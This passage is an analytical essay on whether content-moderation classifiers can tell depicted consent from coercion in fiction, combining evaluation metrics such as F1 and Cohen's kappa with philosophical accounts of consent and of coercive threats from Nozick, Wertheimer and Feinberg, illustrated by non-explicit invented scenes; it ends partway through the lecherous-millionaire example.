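# Can a Classifier Tell Depicted Consent from Coercion in Fiction?

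## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Depicted consent is consent that a character gives within a story, as opposed to consent by any real person. Fiction websites, film-rating bodies and AI companies often have one rule for a sex scene between willing characters and another for a scene in which somebody is coerced, and they would like software to tell the two apart. There is a good deal of text to sort. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined 573,453 English-language conversations that people had with ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for fiction in 34 per cent of them, and about a quarter of those were sexually explicit. (A few very heavy users account for most of this. With one conversation per user, the share for fiction drops to 7.1 per cent.)

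Consent, in general, is an agreement that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Coercion is pressure, typically a threat, that gets someone to comply in a way that undermines their consent. Most of the rules concern sex, though a coerced signature, confession or marriage raises the same problem. The definitions are easy to accept and hard to apply. Take this invented scene:

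Ruth and Owen, both in their thirties, are in the bar of a conference hotel. Owen will decide next week whether to renew Ruth's contract. She says she ought to go up to her room. He says of course, nobody is keeping her, and orders two more drinks. She looks at the lift, sits down again and kisses him.

One reader labels the scene consensual because Owen makes no threat and tells Ruth she is free to go, and because she starts the kiss. Another labels it coerced because Ruth knows what Owen will decide next week and because she looked at the lift. Both have read the text carefully and accurately. They may disagree about why Ruth sat down, which the scene doesn't state, or they may agree that she was thinking of her contract but disagree about whether that undermines her consent.

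A classifier is a program that reads a text and assigns it a label from a fixed list, often with a score. The question is whether a classifier can tell depicted consent from coercion, both in scenes like this one and in easier ones. This is hard to answer partly because people who ask for such a program often want several different things from it.

### Four questions behind one label

"Non-consensual" looks like the answer to a single question. Organisations use it, and labels like it, to settle as many as four.

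The *content question* is whether the scene contains sex or pressure. The *consent question* is whether the act is consensual within the story. The answer depends on fictional truth, meaning what is true in the story, whether or not the text states it. The *endorsement question* is what attitude the work takes to what it depicts, for example approving, eroticising or condemning it. The *handling question* is whether whoever hosts the text should warn readers about it, restrict it or remove it.

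A story can depict coercion without endorsing it. A courtroom novel, for example, can describe a rape and condemn it throughout, while a romance that presents a boss's threats as courtship endorses the coercion it depicts. A website could reasonably put a warning on both, remove only the romance, or leave both up for adults.

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films in the United Kingdom, works with roughly this separation. In its *Sexual Violence* statement, the BBFC accepts sexual violence as a legitimate theme but reserves the power to cut scenes that may do harm by eroticising or endorsing it. So a yes to the content question does not settle the handling question, which depends largely on whether the scene endorses the violence. Under a later BBFC guide, the board may also intervene, even at the adults-only rating, when a realistic portrayal encourages imitation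 or dulls the viewer's empathy.

Category lists for AI moderation can be less consistent about depiction. In the list that *ProGuard* (2025) uses for a safety classifier, *self-harm* includes content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, but *violence* includes only content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering. The list therefore covers a novel that depicts a suicide but not one that depicts a murder without gore. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades violent content by severity and puts praise for violence at the same level as descriptions of extreme violence, so someone who sees only the grade cannot tell whether the text was a recruiting pamphlet or a war novel.

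Other rules combine several questions by design. One in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training language models, bars depictions that glorify, eroticise or normalise non-consensual sexual acts, but adds that literary depictions are not automatically violations. To apply it, a classifier must judge content, consent and endorsement correctly. If it is right about each 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it is right about all three only about 73 per cent of the time, and it must still apply the clause about literature.

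Endorsement is the easiest of these to overlook, because the same words can appear in a text that endorses what it depicts and in one that doesn't. This problem is well known in hate-speech detection. A post that calls it ignorant to describe gay people as a burden on society has to repeat the insult to reject it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examined classifiers that confuse using hateful language with mentioning it, and found that explaining the distinction in the instructions reduced the errors. The problem is common in fiction too, since an author who writes a villain's speech need not mean any of it.

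### Two ways to build a classifier

In the traditional method, a program learns from labeled examples. Someone chooses a list of labels, such as "consensual", "coerced" and "unclear". Annotators, the people who label texts for training or testing, then apply these labels to a large collection of scenes. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls the human answers *gold labels*. The developers split the collection into a training set, a development set and a test set. The program learns from the training set, and the developers use the development set to adjust it. They hold back the test set until the end so that the final score reflects scenes that are new to the program.

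What the program learns depends on its design. The simplest design in the chapter, naive Bayes, learns by counting how often each word appears in texts labelled "coerced" and in texts labelled "consensual". Given a new text, it multiplies together the probabilities of the text's words under each label, weights each product by how common the label is, and picks the label with the larger result. Because it ignores word order, it must give the same label to "She did agree and he did not threaten her" and "She did not agree and he did threaten her", which contain the same words. Modern language models take word order into account, so they can distinguish the two sentences.

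Under either design, the program gets examples but no rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how a traditional safety classifier never sees the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from what the flagged texts have in common. Those shared features may not be the ones the annotators cared about. If most of the coerced scenes in a training set happen in offices, the classifier learns to treat the word "office" as evidence of coercion. If the platform changes its policy, someone has to retrain the classifier.

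In the newer method, the developer writes the policy into a language model's prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and puts the scene after it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this arrangement, along with a variant that adds a few worked examples of violations and non-violations. The developer can then change the policy by editing its text. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model outputs a probability that the text breaks the rule instead of a yes or no, and a threshold turns this probability into a label. A scene with a probability of 0.6 is labeled a violation if the threshold is 0.5 and acceptable if it is 0.8. Someone has to choose the threshold, because it can't be derived from the story.

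A model that is given a definition does not necessarily follow it. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions in a guide to labelling news about protests, so that each label name came with another label's definition. A model that followed the definitions would have changed its answers to match. The one they tested gave the answer that fitted the new definition 11 per cent of the time, and the answer that fitted the original scheme 56 per cent of the time. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, so the figures don't predict how the strongest current systems would perform, but the worry still applies to them. A platform might define "coerced" narrowly, as compliance under threat of violence, and get back labels that reflect the word's usual meaning.

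A written rule can also omit a clause that readers need to decide a case. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates annotators who receive a definition of "protest" without the clause that excludes violent events. Both human and model annotators then count violent events as protests, because the definition they were given doesn't exclude them. The simulation builds in this result, but the same thing could easily happen with Ruth and Owen. A rule that mentions threats but not power over someone's job helps neither reader.

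Adding a clause about power over someone's job would lead both readers to label the scene "coerced" without changing their minds about Ruth. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this kind of labelling *prescriptive*. Annotators apply one stated belief, so any disagreement points to a mistake or a bad guideline. *Descriptive* labelling records what the annotators themselves believe, so disagreement is part of the finding. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) used descriptive labels, having people mark whether passages of fan fiction needed a warning and accepting their disagreement. A classifier can at best learn a policy from prescriptive labels, or what a particular group of readers tends to think from descriptive ones.

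### Scoring the classifier, and scoring the readers

Imagine 1,000 scenes, of which annotators have labelled 50 as coerced. A classifier flags 60 scenes, and 40 of those flags are right. Its *precision*, the share of flagged texts that it rightly flagged, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its *recall*, the share of the relevant texts that it found, is 40/50, or 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

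Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, can be misleading here. This classifier makes 30 mistakes in 1,000, which is 97 per cent accuracy, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95 per cent and have a recall of zero. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin warn against using accuracy when the thing sought is rare.

Violating content is often rare. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7 per cent of them unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 on those posts and a recall of 0.12. Every flag was right, but the system missed nearly nine unsafe posts in ten. The ordinary average of the two numbers is 0.56, but the F1 was only 0.22 because F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. The best model in the study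 reached an F1 of 0.60 when given the full written policy, and 0.59 when given past decisions to imitate instead. Yet its precision was only 0.55, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. F1 treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad, but the false alarm may matter more to a novelist whose book is removed because of it.

All of these scores take the gold labels for granted. Ruth and Owen's scene has no obvious gold label, so one also needs to know how far the annotators agree with each other. Suppose two readers label 100 scenes:

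| | Second reader: coerced | Second reader: not coerced |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: coerced | 20 | 10 |
| First reader: not coerced | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 scenes, so raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would come about by luck. Each reader says "coerced" 30 per cent of the time, so if they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "coerced" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the scenes and both say "not coerced" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. An agreement score measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

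kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The readers' agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common score, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with more than two annotators and when some labels are missing.

A widely used scale rates a kappa of 0.52 as "moderate", but James (2026) reports in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that researchers dispute the cut-offs and that some consider fixed ones too rigid for subjective tasks. Kappa also depends strongly on how rare a label is. If the two readers both said "coerced" for 2 scenes and "not coerced" for 90, and disagreed on the other 8, with each calling 4 of them "coerced", their raw agreement would rise to 0.92 but their kappa would fall to 0.29.

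If we treat the first reader's labels in the table as gold and score the second reader as a classifier, precision and recall are both 20/30, so F1 is 0.67. A competent human reader therefore gets 0.67 on this test. F1 alone doesn't show whether a program with the same score reads just as well or fails on scenes that everyone else finds easy.

Published scores suggest that judging whether a work endorses what it depicts is harder than judging its content. On questions of content, Gupta and colleagues had a kappa among themselves of 0.90 for whether a conversation asked for fiction and 0.80 for whether it was sexually explicit. Their classifier also did better on fiction, with an F1 of 0.95, than on explicit material, with 0.76. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) uses a collection in which six annotators per meme judged whether it was sexist and then its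 intention, including whether it expressed or condemned sexism. The kappa was 0.28 for the first judgment and about 0.19 for the second. The drop is in the expected direction, though memes differ from novels and scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

High agreement between coders can also mislead. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a scheme for labelling politicians' statements after European summits. The scheme's original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. Much of what the original coders agreed on was apparently never written down, so a language model working from the published rules would lack it too.

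Tai and Li distinguish four possible sources of an apparent error. Suppose a classifier labels Ruth and Owen's scene "consensual" and the gold label is "coerced". The classifier may have misapplied a clear rule, the rule may be badly worded, or the gold label may be wrong. Or the existing definition may lack a criterion needed to settle the dispute, in which case rewording would not help. Whether unspoken power over someone's job can coerce her looks like a dispute of this last kind.

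### Five test scenes

The following invented scenes are difficult for different reasons. All the characters are adults.

- THE RENT. A tenant has fallen behind, and her landlord has every legal right to evict her. He tells her that he will do it unless she sleeps with him, and she does.

- THE GAME. A wife says "no" and her husband carries on. In an earlier chapter the two of them agreed that her "no" is part of a game.

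- THE NARRATOR. A man describes an evening with his employee, who is silent throughout. She plainly wanted him, he reports, and his is the only account.

- THE SPELL. An enchantment makes a knight desire a woman he had barely noticed. He goes to her and tells her, truthfully, that he wants her.

- THE SIGNATURE. A man's brother asks him to sign away his farm, and mentions what befell the last person who refused. The man signs.

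## What consent is: a state of mind, a communication, or both

THE GAME and THE SPELL are hard to label even though nobody in them makes a threat. The husband ignores his wife's "no", but she agreed to that beforehand. The knight says what he wants, but he wants it only because he is enchanted. Labeling either scene requires knowing what a person must think, say or do to consent, and philosophers disagree about this.

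Philosophers mostly agree about what consent does. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. By saying yes, the friend waives the right behind the traveller's duty not to take the car, so taking it no longer wrongs the friend in that way. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), finds something magical in our power to change, by an act of will, what others may do.

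Consent does not make an act right in every respect. Taking a friend's car with permission may still be wrong if the friend's family badly needs it that week. Similarly, two characters can have consensual sex that betrays one character's husband, so calling a scene consensual denies only that it contains one particular wrong.

### Consent as a state of mind

On the mental account, consent is entirely a state of mind. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) explains that defenders of this account disagree about which mental state it is. Hurd thinks a person consents to sex by intending that it take place. Larry Alexander thinks she consents by intending to forgo any complaint about it, and Kimberly Ferzan thinks she consents by deciding that the contact is "ok with me". All three think that consent is complete before anyone speaks, and that speaking only informs the other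 person that it has been given.

The best argument for the view that consent is a state of mind starts from autonomy. Alexander, in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)* (1996), holds that someone who can't change other people's obligations by consenting is not fully autonomous. If the point of consent is to give people control over who may touch them or use their things, their own decision should be enough. If they also had to communicate it, their control would depend on luck, since, as Renzo points out, an email giving permission may end up in a spam filter.

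Renzo also imagines a parent who watches on a security camera as an estranged son prepares to take money from the parent's car. The parent can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so the parent silently consents. Renzo thinks this consent is valid, and that the parent can honestly tell the police that the son did not steal. He admits that others will see the parent's response as forgiveness instead.

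*How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape* (Ferzan and Westen, 2016) offers a more persuasive case. A woman is terrified that a man will rape and kill her, so she pretends to welcome sex with him. He has no idea that she is afraid. If consent were only outward expression, she would have consented, which is hard to believe. A defender of the mental account can say that she was raped but that the man may lack the guilty mind required for a conviction.

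The hardest case for the mental account comes from its own defenders. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen describe Sue, who wants to have sex with Sam but fears that he will think less of her if she shows it. She resists him with some force at every step. He carries on, and she is delighted. They allow that Sam is culpable if he saw a significant risk that she was not consenting, but maintain that he did not wrong her.

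The mental account gives awkward results when applied to fiction. If a man overpowers a woman who is fighting him off, the scene counts as consensual if the narrator reports that she was secretly willing. Critics of sexual stereotypes object to this kind of story. Bianchi (2022), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, argues that sexist material in which women refuse what they really long for encourages men to ignore refusals. One could fairly reply that this objection concerns endorsement, which should be kept separate from the question of consent. But a platform that adopted the mental account would still have to label such scenes "consensual".

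### Consent as communication

Tom Dougherty defends the opposite view in "Yes Means Yes" (2015). He argues that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high, as with sex, this behaviour must be communication.

One of Dougherty's arguments compares consent with promising. A person who promises takes on a duty, while a person who consents releases someone else from one. A promise made only in someone's head binds nobody. Since promising and consent have opposite effects on duties but are otherwise alike, he expects consent to need communication as well.

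His other argument concerns accountability. Smith (2024) sets it out in *Does morally valid consent require communication?* If Y has sex with X without X's consent, X should be able to confront Y and expect Y to make amends. This requires both of them to believe that X did not consent, and each to believe that the other believes it. Such a shared belief normally depends on something public, usually communication.

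Many American colleges have "affirmative consent" rules, which require a clear signal of agreement. According to the blog post *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016), these rules enforce only what morality already requires if Dougherty is right that consent must be communicated, but they demand more than morality does if consent is just a state of mind.

Alexander, Hurd and Westen accept Dougherty's view of promises but reject his view of consent. Alexander and Ferzan prefer to compare consent to abandoning property. If Jane leaves her lawnmower in the driveway, intending never to reclaim it, anyone who takes it is not a thief, whatever he believes, because she has already given it up in her mind. Dougherty replies with a case in which Harriet leaves a scarf at Ian's party, decides it isn't worth fetching, tells nobody, and later changes her mind. Surely she can still ask for it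 back as her own, but if deciding to abandon it were enough, it would no longer be hers.

Dougherty seems to have the stronger argument in the exchange about scarves, but it is unclear how far it applies to sex. Renzo reasonably objects that anyone who models consent on promising has already assumed that it requires communication, and anyone who models it on abandonment has assumed that it doesn't.

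Dougherty himself supplies the difficult case for his view. Sid and Sara are inexperienced. Each is willing to have sex if the other is, and neither would hold it against the other, but both are too shy to show their willingness. Sid assumes that Sara will refuse if she is unwilling, and they have sex. Dougherty has to call this non-consensual, which puts Sid in the same category as Tony, who has sex with Teresa knowing that she is unwilling.

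He answers by separating whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Sid and Tony both act impermissibly, but what Tony does is far worse. The law could use two definitions of consent, "behavioural" and "mental", and reserve its heavier penalties for sex without mental consent. This distinction is reasonable for a philosopher or a legislator, but a classifier with only two labels, "consensual" and "non-consensual", can't make it. Adding a score doesn't help, because the score measures how confident the classifier is, not how bad the act was.

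### Requiring both

Strictly speaking, Dougherty's own view is a hybrid, since he requires both the right attitude and its communication. One could also hold that expression is enough by itself, and some legal definitions come close to that. The three accounts can be compared by asking whether the person is willing and whether they express it:

| | Mental account | Expression alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
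| Willing, and expresses it | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Willing, but doesn't express it (Sara) | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Unwilling, but expresses willingness (the frightened woman) | No consent | Consent | No consent |
| Unwilling, and doesn't express willingness (Teresa) | No consent | No consent | No consent |

The accounts agree when a character's mind and behaviour match. A classifier could therefore do well on a test set of straightforward scenes even if the labelling guide didn't define "consent". The lack of a definition would become a problem in scenes where a character hides what he or she thinks, which are not rare in novels.

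A hybrid view is attractive because it protects both people. The person consenting has an interest in controlling what others may do. The other person, as Renzo stresses, has a strong interest in knowing whether they have consent, so that they don't do wrong by accident. The drawback is that Sara and the frightened woman receive the same label, although Sara was shy and the other woman feared for her life.

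Renzo separates such cases by calling consent "full-blooded" when a person has the right state of mind and the other person is sensitive to it, whether or not anyone communicates. He calls it "defective" when the person has that state of mind but the other is not sensitive to it. In his view, defective consent still removes the main wrong, but the other person still owes something, such as an apology or an explanation. The parent's silent consent on the security camera is presumably defective. A labelling guide could add a third label for defective consent, but annotators would then have to judge what the second character noticed as well as what the first one thought.

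### Wanting is something else

On the mental account, consenting to sex is different from wanting it. In *The Complexities of Sexual Consent Among College Students* (2016), Muehlenhard, Humphreys and colleagues point out that someone may want sex but be unwilling to have it, perhaps because there is no condom or because it would mean cheating on a partner. People may also be willing to have sex they don't want, to please a partner or to conceive a child.

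Zoë Peterson and Charlene Muehlenhard measured the difference in a 2007 study of female college students. Of the participants, 77 described a rape and 87 described consensual intercourse. They rated how much they had wanted sex beforehand on a scale from −3 (strongly unwanted) to 3 (strongly wanted). Artime and Peterson (2015), in *Feelings of Wantedness and Consent During Nonconsensual Sex*, report the main figures. Among the women who described consensual sex, 50 per cent rated it as unwanted to some degree. Among those who described a rape, 19 per cent recalled some feeling of wanting sex beforehand, though they had not agreed to it. (This does not mean that they wanted to be raped, as Artime and Peterson take care to point out.)

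The women who described a rape also rated the statement "I felt that I consented or agreed to this experience" from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very much true). All of them had either communicated a refusal or been too intoxicated to agree, yet 46 per cent chose a number above 1. Later events may have coloured their memories, but the answers are still a problem for the mental account. If inner willingness comes in degrees, a defender of that account has to say how much of it amounts to consent, and a vague answer is especially troubling when a woman refused aloud while feeling partly willing.

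Artime and Peterson then surveyed 189 undergraduate women who had been raped. Those who recalled feeling more consent tended to blame themselves more, while those who recalled wanting sex more tended to blame their own character less. These opposite associations with blame suggest that wanting and consenting are different things.

Readers nevertheless confuse consent with wanting and pleasure. In *Consent, wantedness, and pleasure*, Hills, Seib and colleagues ran four experiments using vignettes that varied whether a sexual encounter was consensual, wanted and pleasurable. Even when the encounter was not consensual, wanting and pleasure influenced whether participants considered it rape. Annotators who label fiction may well do the same. A classifier trained on their labels would then learn to treat a racing pulse, which is common in romance novels, as evidence of consent.

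### Is consent the right thing to ask about?

The philosopher Quill Kukla, who published the argument in 2018 as Rebecca Kukla, thinks that this discussion is too narrow. Consent and refusal are answers to a request, so theories of consent tend to picture one person asking for sex and the other granting or denying it. Bianchi, who sets out Kukla's argument before criticising it, notes that a request presents the act as a benefit to the person asking and a burden on the person asked. Kukla thinks that good sex more often begins with an invitation, which people accept or decline, or with the offer of a gift. People also use language to settle what they like and how to stop, for example by agreeing in advance on a *safe word* that signals that an activity must end at once.

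Searching for a question followed by a "yes" will miss some depictions of consent. A long-married couple in a novel may have sex without either of them asking or saying yes, and most readers would find nothing wrong with the scene.

Bianchi replies that invitations can hide inequality. An invitation presents sex as good for both people, which makes it awkward to turn down, and women in particular learn to be polite. In her example, a man in a bar offers a woman a drink. Men often take even a polite refusal as rude, and the woman has to give reasons. The scene in Ruth and Owen's hotel bar is much like this. Owen orders two more drinks without ever asking Ruth for anything. In Kukla's terms this looks like an invitation that Ruth accepts, but the man making it will decide on her contract next week.

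Bianchi's reply shows why replacing "did she consent?" with "did she accept an invitation?" doesn't make the question easier, though it doesn't show that Kukla is wrong about how good sex begins. Kukla is mainly interested in sex that goes well, whereas people who want a classifier are usually looking for scenes where it goes badly.

### Agreement that doesn't count

A person can agree to something, in mind and aloud, without giving consent that makes it permissible. Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), distinguishes *factual* consent from *legal* consent. A woman factually consents to sex when she chooses it, even if only as the best option in the circumstances. She legally consents when she chooses it under conditions in which the law accepts her choice as a defence to rape. Ferzan and Westen later call the bare choice *assent* and describe valid consent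 as assent plus enough freedom, knowledge and capacity.

Confusing the senses of "consent" can have serious results. Westen recalls a grand jury in Austin, Texas, that dismissed a rape charge against an armed burglar. At knifepoint, the woman had agreed to submit if he wore a condom, and the jurors took this for consent. Westen suspects they were confused about the word rather than morally perverse. An annotator asked only "Does she consent?" could make the same mistake.

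Incapacity, deception and pressure can each prevent assent from being valid consent. A character may be too drunk to follow what is happening. She may sleep with a man who is impersonating her husband, or sign away her house in the belief that the paper is a receipt. According to the abstract of *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, the person must be competent, act voluntarily and understand what she is authorising. Applying these requirements still involves deciding how drunk is too drunk to consent and which lies make consent invalid.

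Dougherty's test for when pressure invalidates consent fits Ruth's case rather well. In his account, consent is invalid when a person consents because she thinks she would or might suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty is illegitimate. Ruth's consent would therefore be invalid if she kisses Owen because she thinks she might otherwise lose her contract, and that penalty would be illegitimate, even if Owen threatened nothing. Deciding which penalties are illegitimate requires a theory of threats.

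This is why whether someone consented is often not a factual question, even though it sounds like one. In a University of Oxford (2026) podcast with Ferzan, the interviewer observes that to ask whether X consented is, deep down, to ask a question "of moral argument". The two readers of Ruth's scene may disagree about that moral question.

### What to look for in the text

If consent is a state of mind, a labeller looks for it in a character's reported thoughts and treats words and gestures only as evidence of those thoughts. If consent is a communication, the label depends on words and gestures directed at the other person, and a private thought can't change it. A view that combines the two requires evidence of both the state of mind and its communication. Whether consent is valid often depends on facts from elsewhere in the book, such as whether one character employs the other.

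Adding one sentence to Ruth's scene shows how the two accounts differ: "She had been hoping all week that he would ask her to stay." On the mental account, this is strong evidence of consent, though hoping is not quite the same as being willing. It changes nothing if only expression counts, because Owen can't hear it.

Muehlenhard and colleagues argue that laws and university policies based solely on inner willingness would be unworkable because nobody can observe it. This practical case for relying on behaviour is much weaker for fiction, where narrators often report what characters are thinking. A novel may therefore give a labeller better evidence of willingness than a court could get, though a film script or a chapter told from the other character's point of view may give no such evidence.

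Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Muehlenhard and colleagues separate explicit agreement, such as "I will have sex with you", from behaviour that an observer interprets as willingness, and note that most people rely on indirect signals. Ruth's kiss is one such signal, and its meaning depends partly on who interprets it. Refusals can be indirect too, and Clausen (2020) argues in *"Next Time" Means "No"* that we need to get better at recognising indirect refusals. Ruth may already be refusing when she says that she ought to go up to her room, but a program that looks for the word "no" would miss it.

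In THE GAME, looking for the word "no" leads to the opposite error. A labeller who sees only the page on which the wife says it will find a refusal and label the scene non-consensual. But the earlier chapter shows that the word doesn't express a refusal between these two people, and their earlier agreement can count as her expression of consent. The scene is therefore consensual if judged only by what she expresses.

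On the mental account, the label depends on whether she is willing tonight. Her earlier agreement suggests that she is, but the scene doesn't include her thoughts. If we learn on the next page that she has come to hate the game and doesn't know how to say so, the scene is non-consensual on the mental account and on a hybrid account, but still consensual on an account based only on expression. A guide might instead say that an earlier agreement always counts as consent. That rule would rely on what Westen calls *imputed* consent, where people treat someone as having chosen an act that she did not choose.

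In THE SPELL, the knight is willing and tells the woman that he wants her, which she would naturally take as willingness. He therefore gives factual consent on all three accounts. But he wants her only because of the enchantment, so it is doubtful that his consent is valid. Nobody has threatened him, and he may know what he is agreeing to. The problem is closest to incapacity, with the enchantment working like a drug. If so, the scene is non-consensual but not coerced, and a list with only "consensual" and "coerced" has no correct label for it. The woman may not know about the spell, in which case his consent could be invalid without her being at fault.

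A labelling guide can deal with this by choosing one account and stating it, including what makes consent invalid. Or it can ask annotators to record the elements separately, much as Dougherty suggests that the law might use two definitions at once:

| | Willing? | Expressed? | Wanted? | Possible reason it is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THE GAME | Not reported; earlier agreement suggests yes | Earlier agreement, then "no" | Not reported | None in the scene |
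| THE SPELL | Yes | Yes | Yes | The enchantment |
| Ruth and Owen | Not reported | She stays and kisses him | Not reported | His power over her contract |

Recording the elements takes longer and gives annotators more chances to make mistakes, but it lets a platform derive its label from the table by a rule and change that rule without having anyone reread the scenes. If the guide neither chooses an account of consent nor has annotators record the elements, each annotator has to choose an account privately. The resulting disagreements will lower the agreement score just as careless reading would, and nobody will be able to tell which caused the drop.

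## What makes pressure coercive

Under Dougherty's test, consent is invalid when someone gives it to avoid an illegitimate penalty. Applying the test requires knowing which penalties are illegitimate, and philosophers have mostly approached that question by asking what a coercive threat is. The modern discussion starts with Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener still ranks it as the most important modern contribution.

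### Nozick's conditions

Nozick sets out what must be true for one person, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his answer to six conditions:

1. P wants to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message is that if Q does A, P will respond in a way that makes A the less attractive choice.
4. Q finds this credible.
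5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly to make P's response less likely.

When a gunman demands a wallet, A is the act of keeping it. In the scenes platforms care about, A is usually a refusal, such as refusing sex or refusing to sign something.

Under the fifth condition, coercion has to succeed. If the victim laughs at the threat and walks off, the gunman has at most tried to coerce her. Under the sixth, the victim has to comply because of the threat. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity, so on Nozick's account this isn't coercion. A scene that shows only the gun and the victim handing over her wallet doesn't show why she complied.

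Nozick's full version also requires Q to know that P is threatening him. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick, illustrates this with a man who says "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot. The listener has noticed a rock hanging over the path and takes the remark for a friendly warning. He stops out of caution rather than giving in to a threat, so on Nozick's account he was not coerced.

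Wording is a poor guide to whether a statement is a warning or a threat, because the same words can be either. Suppose an employer announces that he will close the factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open even with a union, but commits himself to closing in order to sway the vote, he is threatening them. If he would prefer to close a unionized factory anyway, and tells them only to inform them, he is warning them.

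### Threats, offers and baselines

A threat and an offer can also have the same wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline situation to compare the proposal with. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber is making a threat because normally nobody would shoot his victim for keeping her money. A salesman with a holiday package is making an offer because a customer who turns it down goes without a free holiday, as he would have anyway.

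Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. But "expected" can mean what will probably happen (a predictive baseline) or what ought to happen (a moralised baseline), and the two give different results in his best-known example. A slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer on the predictive baseline, because the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat on the moralised baseline, because nobody should be beating him at all.

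The moralised baseline looks clearly right here, but another of Nozick's examples counts against it. A drug dealer regularly sells an addict a dose for $20. Now he will sell it only if the addict also does something unpleasant. Compared with the usual sale, this is a threat. Compared with a moral baseline on which the dealer sells no drugs, it looks like an offer. Nozick thinks it is a threat. When the two baselines differ, he uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the usual sale.

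This gives the right answers, but it is hard to see why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. Michael Gorr proposed letting preferences decide every case. But most employees would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so by that standard an employer who says "do your work or I'll fire you" is coercing them.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives up on preferences and relies on what the recipient is owed. His test has two parts:

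- *The proposal is wrongful.* P says that he will make Q worse off than Q ought to be if Q refuses. Usually this means violating Q's rights.
- *Q has no reasonable alternative.* The choice must be one in which Q can reasonably only give in.

The first part explains why "sleep with me or I'll fire you" is coercive and "do your work or I'll fire you" is not. The second part excludes threats that are wrongful but trivial, and it also depends on what P demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but it would not entitle them to commit murder.

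Counting the available alternatives won't settle the second part, because one has to judge which of them are reasonable. Perhaps arithmetic could replace that judgment. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), proposes that P coerces Q only if

value to Q of complying and escaping the penalty − value to Q of refusing and suffering it ≥ n

where n is a threshold. With a highwayman the difference is enormous. With "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" it is negative. But what about "your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer"? Complying saves the victim a dollar. Zimmerman is unsure whether this is coercion, and doubts that anyone can set the threshold precisely.

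Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), uses a similar measure, how much worse the threatened outcome would be for the victim than meeting the demand. According to *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout on the book, Feinberg judges both by the victim's own values, at least when nobody else's interests are at stake. Someone with a pathological terror of being patted on the back could then be coerced by the threat of a pat. A novelist could make such a fear convincing, but an annotator would have to know about it from elsewhere in the novel.

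### The lecherous millionaire

In Feinberg's most famous example, a woman's child will die without expensive treatment that she can't afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. He didn't cause the child's illness, and if she refuses, he will do nothing.

The millionaire's proposal is an offer on a predictive baseline. The child would die without him and will still die if she refuses, so the proposal leaves her no worse off and gives her an option she didn't have before.

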